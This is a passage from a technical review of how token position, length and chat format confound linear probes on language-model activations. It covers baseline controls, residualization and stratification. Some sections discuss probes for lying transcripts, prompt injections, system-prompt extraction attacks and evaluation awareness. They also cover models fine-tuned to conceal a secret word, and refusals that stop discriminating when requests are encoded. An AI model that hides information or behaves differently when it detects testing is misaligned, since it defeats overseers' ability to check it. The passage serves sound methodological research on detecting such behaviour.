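| 12–24 | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.036 |
| 25–49 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| 50–99 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 100–199 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 200–255 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The result hardly changed on random tokens. In Llama, the average was 0.012 on natural text and between 0.011 and 0.013 on random tokens. This is good evidence that the leak comes from the architecture and not from regularities in how texts begin and end.

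The contribution of each of the two mechanisms is less certain. To separate them, Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask from the trained models and treated the remaining leakage as the contribution of the activations. Over all heads, 35% of the leakage remained in Llama, 9% in Qwen and 12% in Mistral. However, their layer-by-layer figures range from 50% to 70% in Llama and from about 50% to 90% in Mistral. An overall share can't be lower than the share in every layer, so the two sets of figures can't describe the same quantity. Removing the mask also puts a model into a state that didn't occur in training.

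With the mask removed, replacing the start marker's embedding with a random token's cut the remaining leakage at the first five tokens by 40%, so the fixed signal from the first token accounts for much of it but not all. Deleting the single direction that best predicts the index lowered the average leakage by only 3%, compared with 17% from switching off 52 random heads, so position seems to be spread over many directions.

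All of these numbers are measurements of attention logits, not probe accuracy. A logit is one number for a pair of tokens, while a probe receives thousands of numbers and can weight those that track the index. A small ΔR² at index 100 therefore doesn't limit what a probe could recover there.

### Position in the activations of rotary decoders

Averaging gives more direct evidence. Averaging the activations at index 100 over thousands of unrelated texts largely cancels the effects of content, leaving what is typical of that index. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) uses this method to split GPT-2's activations into position and context parts, and likens it to a two-way analysis of variance. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, applied it to versions of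 the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, using 32,000 text samples. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had clearly distinct averages. By the seventh layer, the averages were spread out over all positions.

Dong and colleagues also tested what makes the average activations at later positions distinct. They removed the averages of the first four tokens from the attention computation and compared the new averages beyond token 256 with the old ones. In a model without position encodings, the cosine similarity fell to −0.18, so the later averages had depended heavily on the early tokens. In the rotary model it fell only to 0.85, presumably because the rotations supply fresh information about distance at every layer. Even when the averages are distinct, a probe may fail to identify the position of a single activation, because the content of a text can change the activation much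 more than a change of position does.

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, probed single activations. Their prompts list 20 objects and the box each one is in, and a linear probe on the residual stream predicted an item's place in the list. On a 665-million-parameter rotary decoder, the probe was right 94.8% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Place in the list and token index rise together in these prompts, so the result doesn't show which of the two the model encodes, but either would leak a label that depends on position. Accuracy also depends on the architecture. Some recent models limit most layers to a short window of text and apply RoPE only in those layers, with no position encoding in the layers that can read the whole input. In an otherwise matched model of this type, accuracy fell to 82.7%, while a probe for the object in each box stayed at 99%.

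*Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) concludes that RoPE quickly suppresses position in activations, which seems to conflict with the other results on rotary decoders. It describes a hybrid model that uses RoPE and also adds absolute position vectors at the input. Removing those vectors from the activations hurt accuracy more than removing random vectors of equal size, but only up to the second layer. The test covers only the vectors added at the input, so it can't detect position information that the model itself has built in other directions, and the other results indicate that such information exists.

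### Words, sentences and items elsewhere in the prompt

Nanda, in *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, tested whether GPT-2 Small tracks which word of a sequence a token belongs to, as well as its token index. The prompts had a fixed 19-token opening followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each, so the same token index could fall in different words. A linear probe on layer 3 predicted each word's place in the sequence from its last token. Among tokens with the same index, the probe's predictions still tended clearly toward the right word, especially for the early words.

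The experiment took a few hours, and Nanda lists its weaknesses. The post gives no accuracy figure. Token index was not balanced across the seven classes, so the probe could partly rely on it. The probe could also use whether the last token begins with a space. A leading space there marks a one-token word, which makes a later word number more likely at a given index. Still, the experiment suggests that two classes matched on token index may remain distinguishable by word count.

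Lequeu and colleagues trained a probe to predict how far through its sentence or line each token was. The probe reached an R² of about 0.7 in the rotary encoder's middle layers, while the best R² for predicting the absolute index in that encoder was 0.32. In their own architecture, which stores position and meaning separately, all the information about position within the sentence or line came from the part for meaning. A probe could therefore tell the end of a sentence from its middle even in a model that hardly represents the index.

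An activation can also encode the position of something else in the prompt. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, gave models a list of 100 random keys and values and asked for the value of one key. A linear probe on the last token then predicted that key's position in the list. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, there was always a layer at which the probe was almost perfect, even when the model went on to give a wrong answer. If the relevant passage tends to come early in one class and late in the other, a probe at a fixed read position can use that difference to tell the classes apart.

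### The current token, its neighbors and the next token

The read position also determines which word the activation belongs to. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes at every layer of several models to identify the input token. Accuracy was high in the first layers, fell to its lowest around the middle of the network, partly recovered, and dropped again near the end. Researchers often place probes in middle layers, where token identity is hardest to read linearly, but a low score there does not mean the information is gone. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes stored activations as a functionally lossless copy of the input. The probe in the earlier flattery example also has an easier task, because it only has to tell "Yes" from "No" rather than identify one token among tens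 of thousands.

Nearby tokens also leave traces, whose strength depends on the kind of word. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to recover the current token, the three before it and the one after it. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. Other tokens showed no such drop. Feucht and colleagues think the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole name. The activation at a statement's last token could therefore carry quite different information depending on whether the statement ends in a multi-token name or a common word.

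In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), probes for upcoming tokens clearly beat random guessing only for the immediate next token. This can still leak the label, because the next token is often the answer.

### "The capital of Japan", read at two tokens

*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) shows the effect a one-token shift can have. The method subtracts one prompt's activation from that of a closely matched prompt at the same token, then multiplies the difference by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into scores for the next token. The highest-scoring words indicate what separates the two prompts at that point.

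One pair of prompts, run through the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2, begins "The capital of Japan is" and "The currency of Japan is".

| Read at | Next token the model predicts | Words on the capital side | Words on the currency side |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Japan" | "is" in both prompts | location, capitals, city | currencies, denomination, exchanges |
| "is" | a different answer in each prompt | Tokyo, London, Paris | yen, dollar, yuan |

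At "Japan", both prompts lead to the same next word, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels the prediction, and the difference reflects the kind of fact requested. At "is", the predictions differ, and the difference consists largely of candidate answers. A probe trained to distinguish questions about capitals from questions about currencies could therefore succeed at "is", but not at "Japan", by detecting that a city name is about to follow, without using any representation of the question.

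A difference in the current token can obscure other differences between two activations. Tuomi compared a sentence about reading a novel with one about watching a lecture. When both ended in "dull", the difference between their activations yielded words about novels and lectures from the early layers on. When one ended in "dull" and the other in the near-synonym "boring", the difference after the first layer was roughly six to ten times as large and consisted mostly of word endings such as "-ly" and "-ers". The topic became visible only in the last few layers.

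A mismatch at the start of the prompt also affects the activation at the read position. Tuomi contrasted "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was" and read both at "was". At layer 20, the highest-ranked food-related word was near the top of the list. Changing "The" to "the" at the start of one prompt moved that word well down the list, although the tokens at and near the read position were unchanged. The first token's activation in Phi-2 is about twenty times as large as the others, which fits the fixed signal that Ruscio and colleagues describe.

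Tuomi chose these cases from several hundred readings as the most illustrative. The top words also differed almost entirely across five networks that varied only in their random starting weights, although all five made the same distinction.

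## Baselines that never see the content

How strongly an activation encodes a token's index depends on the model, the layer and the length of the text, so researchers can't tell from general measurements how much a particular probe gains from position on a particular dataset. They can test this with controls that remove some or all of the content and leave the rest of the experiment unchanged.

| Control | What changes | Can expose | Misses |
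|---|---|---|---|
| Position-only baseline | The classifier gets the token's index and the sequence length, but no activation | Length | Template, choice of token, wording |
| Structure baseline | The classifier also gets the token's segment and chat role | Length, segment, role | Choice of token, wording |
| Filler text | The model processes filler at the same positions in the same template | Length, segment, template | Wording |
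| Untrained or shuffled weights | The same text goes through a model that has learned nothing | Length, template, individual words | Anything only a trained model can extract |
| Layer-0 probe | The probe reads the embedding, before any attention | A different token at the read position | Anything attention brings in from other tokens |
| Random labels | The probe trains on meaningless labels | Memorization by the probe | Length, template, choice of token, wording |

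### Classifiers on index and structure

A position-only baseline is a classifier trained on just the index of the read token and the length of the sequence, using the same training and test split as the probe. The classifier needs some flexibility, because a logistic regression on the raw index alone can only model a label probability that steadily rises or falls as the index increases.

*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses a position baseline with five inputs: *u*, *u*², *u*³, log(1 + *n*) and *u*·log(1 + *n*), where *i* is the token's index (counted from 0), *n* is the length and *u* = *i*/(*n* − 1). Its structure baseline adds the segment, the chat role, the index within the segment, that index as a fraction of the segment's length, and a flag for the first token. Both baselines are logistic regressions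 that train on four fifths of the transcripts and rank tokens in the rest.

If the probe always reads the last token, *u* is always 1 and only the length varies, so the baseline needs almost no fitting. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares a probe for unsafe prompts with several text-only classifiers, one of which ranks prompts by their number of characters.

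A high baseline score shows that position predicts the label in this dataset. It doesn't show that the probe uses position, because the activation may encode the index too weakly. A score near 0.5 is reassuring only if the test set is large enough. When there is no real difference between the classes, the standard error of an AUROC with *a* positive and *b* negative examples is

√[(*a* + *b* + 1) / (12*ab*)].

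The standard error of a chance-level AUC is about 0.041 with 100 examples per class and 0.013 with 1,000. With 100 per class, a position-only AUC of 0.55 could therefore reflect no leak or a true value as high as 0.63.

### Where 4.7 million explanations mention a threat

Torrielli and colleagues ran both baselines at a very large scale, on a slightly different question from the usual one for probes. A natural language autoencoder has two models: a verbalizer, which writes a short paragraph describing an activation, and a second model, which tries to reconstruct the activation from that paragraph. Each explanation takes about 130 tokens to write, so explaining every token of a long transcript is impractical, and an auditor has to choose which ones to explain.

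Torrielli and colleagues explained every token, 4,705,657 in total, to find out which ones are worth explaining. They used four models and four datasets, which gives 14 combinations because they ran one dataset, Liars' Bench, on only two of the models. Liars' Bench contains honest and lying transcripts. Two other datasets contain prompt injections, which are texts meant to divert the model from its task. The last dataset comes from models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it.

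A separate language model then judged each explanation on its own. For Liars' Bench, it judged whether the explanation indicated that the model was lying, concealing something or stating something it did not believe. Each answer labels a single token by whether the explanation there concerns the threat. The labels don't indicate whether the transcript is deceptive, so none of the scores below measures lie detection.

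Torrielli and colleagues compared the baselines with 13 signals from the model's computation, including how uncertain the model is about the next token, how much its attention heads disagree and how concentrated an activation is in a few large components. The table gives the range of AUROCs across models.

| Dataset | Position only | Structure | Best single signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 0.47–0.58 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.64–0.76 |
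| Tensor Trust (prompt injection) | 0.51–0.55 | 0.65–0.74 | 0.64–0.72 |
| Liars' Bench | 0.48–0.53 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.68–0.72 |
| Secret-word models | 0.56–0.73 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.65–0.80 |

Structure beat the best single signal in 12 of the 14 combinations. The exceptions were the two Gemma models on Tensor Trust, where it scored about 0.01 lower. On Liars' Bench it scored 0.915 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 for Llama-3.3-70B.

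The chat roles of the positive tokens help explain those two scores. On Llama, 67.5% of the positive tokens are in system messages, nearly all of them in the part of the dataset where the system message tells the model to lie. About 11.3% of system-message tokens are positive, compared with 0.4% of user-message tokens, so a classifier can do very well by ranking system-message tokens first. The position-only baseline can't do this, presumably because the same index can fall in a system message in one transcript and in a reply in another. A position-only score near 0.5 therefore doesn't rule out a leak through chat role.

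An auditor who read explanations only for the 5% of tokens selected by structure found at least one relevant explanation almost as often as one who read every explanation. The relative success rate was 96% to 100% on three datasets and 81% on Liars' Bench.

The comparison favors structure in one respect. The structure baseline fits a weight for every feature, while each signal is a single number for which the researchers choose only whether high or low values count as positive. Fitting a whole regression extracts much more from the labels than choosing between two directions does, though Torrielli and colleagues argue that structure gains no advantage because both methods use the labels. Pairing signals also narrows the gap, with the best pair reaching a higher AUROC than structure in six of the 14 combinations. None of the signals is a trained probe on the full activation, so the study doesn't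 show whether such a probe would beat structure.

There is also evidence that the signals carry information beyond structure. Torrielli and colleagues recomputed every AUROC within groups of tokens that shared a segment, chat role and range of positions. If the signals had worked only by distinguishing these groups, their scores should have fallen to about 0.5. Instead, the average over all 13 signals rose slightly, from 0.591 to 0.602. But the strongest signal's score fell in 12 of the 14 combinations, and its average over all 14 fell from 0.695 to 0.665. The largest drop, from 0.682 to 0.540, was on Liars' Bench with Llama, where the strongest signal was agreement among attention heads. That signal had mostly been separating one chat role from another.

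The secret-word models provide an even cleaner test. Torrielli and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of each base model, each to conceal a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"), and gave all three the same prompts. The template and user message therefore have the same text, positions and format in all three copies. The copy's own word appeared in the explanations at 12% to 25% of those tokens and another copy's word at 2.8% at most, a difference that neither position nor format can explain.

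### Filler text at the same positions

A structure baseline can use only the features that someone thought to list. Filler text avoids this limit because the model processes the format directly. The researcher replaces each example's content tokens with filler, keeping the template tokens, segment boundaries and token counts the same, then runs the model and reads the activation at the same index as before. The researcher then trains a new probe on these activations with the original labels. If the probe beats chance on held-out examples, its information about the labels must come from length, segment or template.

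The researcher can also apply the original probe to the filler activations without retraining it. This gives some idea of how much of the format information measured by the retrained probe the original probe has learned to use. The result is harder to interpret than the retrained probe's, because filler differs from anything in the original probe's training data.

The researcher has to insert the filler as tokens, because converting it to text and retokenizing it can change the token count. Repeating a single word may put the model in an unusual state, so random tokens or neutral prose cut to length are probably better. Ruscio and colleagues found that almost as much absolute position leaked into attention on random tokens as on natural text, which gives some support for using random tokens. If the classes have different tokens at the read position, the researcher needs two runs, one that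 keeps those tokens and one that replaces them. The difference between the two scores estimates how much those tokens contribute.

A filler score at chance clears length and template for that dataset, but not wording.

Few researchers, if any, have published baselines of this kind for truth, deception or refusal probes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, ran a related control on refusals themselves. They studied requests written in look-alike characters inside a template that tells the model about the encoding. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. With the encoding, it refused 99% of both, so its refusals no longer depended on whether the request was harmful. To separate the effect of the template from that of the characters, they also put ordinary text inside the same template. In two of their four models,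 the template was responsible for the loss of discrimination between harmful and harmless requests. They also tried to explain the results with a probe, but withdrew that explanation.

### Models that have learned nothing

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested truth probes on Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. They trained four kinds of probe on the model's activations at the final token of true and false statements about animals. The AUROCs were 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four probes on the trained model.

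In a network with random weights, the causal mask can still be enough to make position recoverable, and the activations still depend on the words. If true statements had been much longer than false ones, or had tended to end in different words, the probes would probably have picked up some of that difference. The result is therefore decent evidence against a large leak in this dataset, although it covers only one topic and one layer. A filler run on the trained model would be stronger evidence, because a random network may lack the attention heads that give later tokens a fixed signal from the first token in trained models.

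A researcher can shuffle the trained weights within each weight matrix instead of drawing new random ones. This destroys what the model has learned but keeps the distribution of values, so a difference in scale can't explain the result. A third option is to use a checkpoint from before the first training step, as He, Shen and colleagues (2026) do in *Learning to Read Out*. They also train one probe on the prompt's tokens alone, to test whether surface features are enough, and another on random numbers, to test whether the classifier can fit unrelated inputs.

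### Probes on the embedding

At layer 0, a token's activation is just its embedding, so the model hasn't yet combined it with information from other tokens. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 1B to separate prompts with positive adjectives from prompts with negative ones. The probe was 100% accurate on held-out prompts at layer 0, even though none of the test adjectives appeared in training. Words with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the probe could still classify the new adjectives from their embeddings alone.

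Leung then changed the label so that it depended on both the adjective and a negation. "Not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative, so no single word predicted the label. The linear probe's accuracy was 50% at layer 0 and rose to 100% by layer 8, because the model's layers had to combine the words before the probe could succeed.

Whether a layer-0 probe can detect a leak through length depends on the model and the pooling rule. In a model with learned absolute position embeddings, it can, because the starting activation contains the token's position. In a rotary model, a probe that reads a single token can't detect the leak, but one that averages over the whole prompt can, because the template tokens make up a smaller share of the average in longer prompts.

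The check cannot detect leakage at a template token that is the same in every prompt. All examples have the same embedding there, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 even if label information leaks in at later layers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues initially read activations at such a token, the line break just before the reply. Their probe for short-term versus long-term choices still reached about 93% accuracy at its best layer, compared with 99.2% at the last token of the choice text. Attention could have carried information about format as well as meaning to the line break.

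### An evaluation-awareness probe that changes sign

At such a token, the first few layers are more informative than layer 0. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) probed whether models represent that they are being evaluated. They averaged the differences in last-token activations across 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a test or real use. They tested the resulting direction on prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. All six models had at least one layer with an AUROC above 0.7.

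On Llama-3.3-Nemotron-49B, that layer was among the earliest. The AUROC at the last token was about 0.8 there and close to chance in the rest of the network. When Heidari and colleagues averaged over all the prompt's tokens, the middle and later layers separated the two sets in the wrong direction. The AUROC was about 0.3, meaning the probe scored benchmark prompts as more like real use than the real conversations.

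Heidari and colleagues conclude that the separation is real but that its sign depends on the benchmark. They suggest that this model's training may have spread the signal over more tokens. A difference in format would also fit these results. Chat templates end prompts with fixed tokens, so the early signal must have arrived through the first few attention layers, where little of the computation needed to identify a prompt's purpose could have happened. A direction that represents "this is a test" should also point the same way on every benchmark, whereas one that tracks length could change sign if, for instance, the math and trivia questions they used for calibration were shorter than typical chats and the honesty scenarios were longer.

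They acknowledge that their benchmark and chat prompts differ in topic, style and length, but think these features are unlikely to dominate because the 16 training pairs were matched. Matching keeps length out of the differences they average, but the test prompts can still differ in length, and this would affect the score if the direction partly encodes length.

Heidari and colleagues also tested random directions, which scored about 0.5 at every layer. This control is very unlikely to detect a format leak. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of *A* into 1 − *A*, so the average over random directions is 0.5 for any dataset. Individual random directions also rarely score far from 0.5. Suppose that activations have 5,000 components with equal noise, and that the classes differ by three standard deviations along a "length" direction, which gives that direction an AUROC of 0.98. A random direction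 typically has a cosine of about 1/√5000 with the length direction, so the classes differ by only about 0.04 standard deviations along it, and it scores about 0.51.

Other work on these probes gives mixed results. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varies format and context separately and finds that probes trained in the usual way largely track benchmark format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) notes that, in the same work, training on pairs that decorrelate format from context recovers a genuine signal. Donnelly and colleagues used the model's own sign that it recognized a test as the label. Their contrastive directions had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56, though one reached 0.931 on a single benchmark.

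### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks assign each word a random label to measure how well a probe can memorize. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, is useful for choosing a probe. Shrinking the hidden layer of a small neural network probe from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

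A probe that exploits position can still have high selectivity. A researcher could adapt the control task by drawing a random label for each token index instead of each word. A probe that then predicts the labels on new texts must be recovering the index, at least roughly.

Many papers use a simpler version that shuffles the labels among the examples before retraining. This breaks the label's link to position as well as to content. In the earlier example with a six-token difference in length, position alone has an AUROC of 0.76. After shuffling, the two classes have the same expected length, so the AUROC for position falls to 0.5, as it does for every other feature. Torrielli and colleagues' results show that this control reveals little about structure. Their shuffled labels gave AUROCs between 0.490 and 0.509 on the same data where structure scored up to 0.943 with the true labels.

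*The Model's Tell* (2026) draws too strong a conclusion from a shuffled-label control. It trains probes to detect attacks that try to make a model reveal its system prompt. With shuffled labels, the AUROCs for three models were between 0.500 and 0.521, and the paper concludes that the real scores don't come from memorized samples or from contamination in the evaluation pipeline. The control supports the claim about memorization, but it doesn't rule out that the probes detect a difference in prompt length, because shuffling would have given the same scores near 0.5 even if the attack prompts had been longer than the others.

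Shuffling labels only among examples with the same length and format fixes this, because each length keeps its original proportion of positive examples. In the six-token example, a probe that recovers the index exactly would still score 0.76 after this shuffle, so 0.76 is the baseline. He et al. use a similar control for probes that sort tokens into categories such as animal nouns, shuffling labels within groups of tokens that are alike in frequency, length and a few other properties.

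Control scores far below chance usually point to a problem with the data split. Suppose a dataset has ten true and ten false statements about France. If a random split puts eight of the true ones and six of the false ones in training, a probe may learn that "France" suggests true, but four of the six held-out statements are false. The problem is worse when the data comes in pairs. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* describes a dataset of near-identical texts with opposite labels. When a random split separated the members of a pair, accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244. Keeping pairs together raised it to 0.56.

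Subtracting a below-chance control score from the real accuracy inflates selectivity. Leung reports a peak selectivity of 0.73 for the sentiment probe. The real accuracy was 1.00, so the shuffled-label probe must have scored about 0.27, when chance was 0.50. Selectivity above 0.5 on a balanced two-class task always means that the control scored below chance.

### A login protocol and the best order-blind score

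An experiment on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B used a baseline that sees part of the content, a classifier trained on the transcripts' text. The transcripts came from about 4,000 simulated sessions on a login page, where three failed attempts lock the account and logging out resets the count. The current state never appears in the transcripts, so the model has to infer it from the events. A linear probe identified the correct state out of six 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the text classifier and 20% for always guessing the most common state.

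For some sets of events, the final state depends on their order. A login and a logout, for example, leave the user logged in or out depending on which came last. Here, a method that uses only which events occurred and how often, but not their order, can be right at most 60.4% of the time. This limit is calculated, so a weak baseline classifier can't exaggerate the probe's advantage. The probe scored 80.8%, which is strong evidence that the activations reflect the order of events.

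The experiment also included random labels that depended only on the transcript's phrasing. Because these labels still depend on the template, they can reveal a leak that ordinary shuffling would miss. The results with these labels showed that the high scores in early layers came partly from memorized templates. The rest of the analysis therefore used layer 18, although accuracy was highest at layer 4.

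Even so, one result looks like an effect of position. The probe often confused "two failures" with "locked", and its errors depended on how many uneventful turns followed the last failed attempt. Right after the attempt, it recognized two failures 82% of the time and a locked account 59% of the time. After five to eight uneventful turns, its accuracy fell to 10% for two failures and rose as high as 96% for locked accounts. The model may grow more certain that the account is locked. But a probe that ignored the number of failures and relied on the number of turns since the last one would behave in much the same way if long uneventful stretches were more common after a lockout in the training sessions, which seems likely because a locked account stays locked. A baseline given only the number of turns since the last failed attempt would help to distinguish the two explanations.

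## Statistical removal of length and format

A researcher can also keep the probe's real activations and adjust for length and format statistically. They can subtract from each activation the part that length and format predict, or compare only examples that are alike in length or position.

### Subtracting what length predicts

Let *c* be a list of nuisance variables for one example, such as its number of tokens. Residualization fits a linear regression that predicts every component of the activation *h* from *c*, and keeps what the regression fails to predict:

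r = h − (a + Bc).

The intercepts *a* and slopes *B* minimize the sum of squared residuals over the training examples. The researcher then trains the probe on the residuals *r*. On the training set, no component of *r* correlates with any nuisance variable, so no weighted sum of components does either.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used 444 programming problems to test whether a probe could predict if the code Qwen3-4B was about to write would pass its tests. The probe used the activation at the last prompt token and had an AUROC of 0.881. Di Cicco then regressed each of the activation's 2,560 components on prompt length, and a new probe trained on the residuals scored 0.842. Prompt length alone scored 0.657 with logistic regression, and three nonlinear models of length did no better.

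Residualization removes only the linear effect of length, so the nonlinear models are needed to test how much the remaining effect could explain. Length reaches at most 0.657 in any tested form, so any remaining nonlinear effect could hardly produce 0.842 alone. This is good evidence that the activation contains information about correctness beyond prompt length.

It is less clear what that information is. The problems came in three difficulty tiers, and there was no baseline for difficulty, so the probe may only detect hard problems. It may also detect long solutions. *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that a linear probe can predict how many tokens a model has yet to write. Di Cicco cut off each attempt at 1,024 tokens, so a probe that predicted a long solution would also predict some failures.

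The regression should use only the training examples in each split. In a study that predicted sex from brain scans, *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* found that this gave estimates closer to performance on new data than a regression on the whole dataset did.

### Subtracting real signal

When length and label are correlated, residualization also removes real information about the label. In the earlier example, the index of the last token has a standard deviation of 6 in each class. Suppose the activation has two components, one equal to this index and the other a content signal that is independent of length within each class and whose mean differs by one standard deviation between the classes. On replies of equal length, the content signal has an AUROC of 0.76.

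Deceptive replies are longer, so the content signal rises with length across the whole dataset, and regressing out length removes part of that signal. If the classes are balanced, their mean lengths differ by μ tokens, and length has a standard deviation of σ within each class, then the fraction of the content difference that remains is σ² / (σ² + μ²/4).

| Difference in mean index | Share of content difference left | AUROC after residualization |
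|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 100% | 0.76 |
| 6 tokens | 80% | 0.71 |
| 12 tokens | 50% | 0.63 |
| 18 tokens | 31% | 0.58 |

The researcher can avoid losing the content signal by adding the label to the regression as a predictor and then subtracting only the length term. Within each class, the content signal has no linear relationship with length, so the subtraction leaves it intact. This fails when the nuisance variables determine the label, because the regression then can't separate their effects from the label's.

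### Three kinds of reasoning from three datasets

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested whether Qwen3-14B represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently, using 250 questions of each kind. All the deductive questions came from LogiQA 2.0, all the inductive ones from ARC-Challenge and all the abductive ones from αNLI, so a nuisance variable, the source dataset, determined the label. A linear probe on the last input token at layer 32 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. When the researchers residualized the activations on the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, against 33.3% for chance. They concluded that format explained the entire separation.

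The drop doesn't support that conclusion, because accuracy would have fallen to about chance whatever the activations represented. If one component of the activation were 1 for every deductive question and 0 for all others, a regression on the source dataset would predict it perfectly and leave a residual of zero. More generally, an ordinary regression with an indicator for each dataset gives every component the same mean residual in all three datasets, and so in all three classes. When the class means are equal, the best weights for a logistic regression are all zero. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks the slopes, but with 250 examples per dataset this changes little unless the penalty is large.

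The experiment shows that this dataset cannot separate reasoning type from source, but the model may still represent reasoning type. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting for source may remove genuine signal. They did not test a milder adjustment for only option count and response length, though that could also remove too much. The response comes after the read position, and if reasoning type affects response length, adjusting for length also removes some of the effect of reasoning type.

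The 33.3% accuracy they report for a baseline classifier that uses only the number of answer options also looks wrong. The abductive questions have two options and the others have four, so a classifier that answers "abductive" for two and "deductive" for four would be right 66.7% of the time. When they kept only the two four-option datasets, the activation probe remained nearly perfect, so it does not depend on option count.

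Their other evidence is weak. They compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three kinds, and the best match was the intended kind 42.5% of the time. They call this near random, but with several hundred responses it is well above chance. They also tried to steer the model by adding the difference between two class means to its activations. This corrected 40.0% of previously wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions, but the test had at most 15 questions.

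The raw score of 100% is not evidence for a reasoning signal either, because a probe for the source dataset also scored 100%. Testing whether a probe detects reasoning or format requires data in which format and label vary separately. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* uses such data for evaluation awareness. The standard probe classified 94.5% of ordinary prompts as tests when they were rewritten in a benchmark's format. A probe trained on pairs that varied format and context independently made this error on 7.2% of them and still recognized every test prompt written in a casual style.

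### Traces that remain, and traces that removal adds

Removing length with a linear regression can leave a nonlinear trace of it. In the simplified attention head described earlier, the start marker contributes *v*/*n* to the activation at the *n*th token. Subtracting the best straight line from this curve leaves positive values at the lowest and highest *n* and negative values in between. If one class contains both the shortest and the longest replies, a linear probe can identify that class from what is left. Adding *n*², log *n* or length bins to the regression removes more of the trace.

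Regressing out a nuisance variable can even add information about it, as Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) showed in *Confound-leakage*. Suppose a component is zero in nearly every example and the regression happens to give it a small slope *b* on the length *n*. Subtracting the fitted value turns each zero into −*bn* plus a constant, which determines the length exactly. A linear probe gains little from this, because the residuals don't correlate with length across the training data. A decision tree or neural network could separate out the few nonzero examples and recover the length from the rest.

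*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* describes a case in which removing nuisance variables probably caused leakage. Its models predicted scores on a cognitive test better after the removal of age, sex and education. The paper attributes the improvement to leakage, which it describes as most likely when the nuisance variables correlate strongly with the target and there are many features. Probes on language models meet the second condition because they have thousands of features.

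A score can also legitimately rise after adjustment, because length may have been masking a signal. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) interprets a rise from 0.466 to 0.510 this way, though both values are close to chance. It also residualizes length on itself and gets exactly 0.500, which is a useful check of the code but can't reveal nonlinear traces of length in the activations.

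Conditional probing gives the nuisance variables to the probe as extra inputs, but the probe can nearly ignore them when they are few among thousands of activations. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) added a handful of surface features to 24,576 activation components. The surface features received almost none of the weight, and the joint probe scored about the same as one trained on the activations alone. Yet the surface features and the model's log-probabilities, without the activations, scored 0.681, nearly as much as the activations' 0.683. A researcher who wants to condition on a few variables among thousands should penalize their weights less or fit them first.

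### Comparing examples of similar length

Stratification needs no regression. The researcher sorts the examples into bins by length or position, computes an AUROC within each bin and averages the results. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) uses

AUROC_LC = Σ_b w_b · AUROC_b,

where *w_b* weights each bin by its number of positive–negative pairs. It also residualizes the scores on length within each bin, because examples in the same bin still differ somewhat. One choice makes its results look better than they should. It reports whichever is larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a signal with no information scores above 0.5 on average.

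A length-only classifier can check whether the length bins are narrow enough. In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026), this classifier's AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.530 after matching. Stratifying by length is impossible when lengths hardly vary. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) could not use length groups on one dataset because 99.45% of a model's responses had reached the 256-token limit.

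In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) stratified by position within a model's reasoning. They had GPT-5 label each passage as one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic, then predicted the label in three ways. The ranges cover three models.

| Classifier input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position in the reasoning | 0.71–0.75 |
| Words in the passage | 0.80–0.85 |
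| Mean activation over the passage | 0.90–0.94 |

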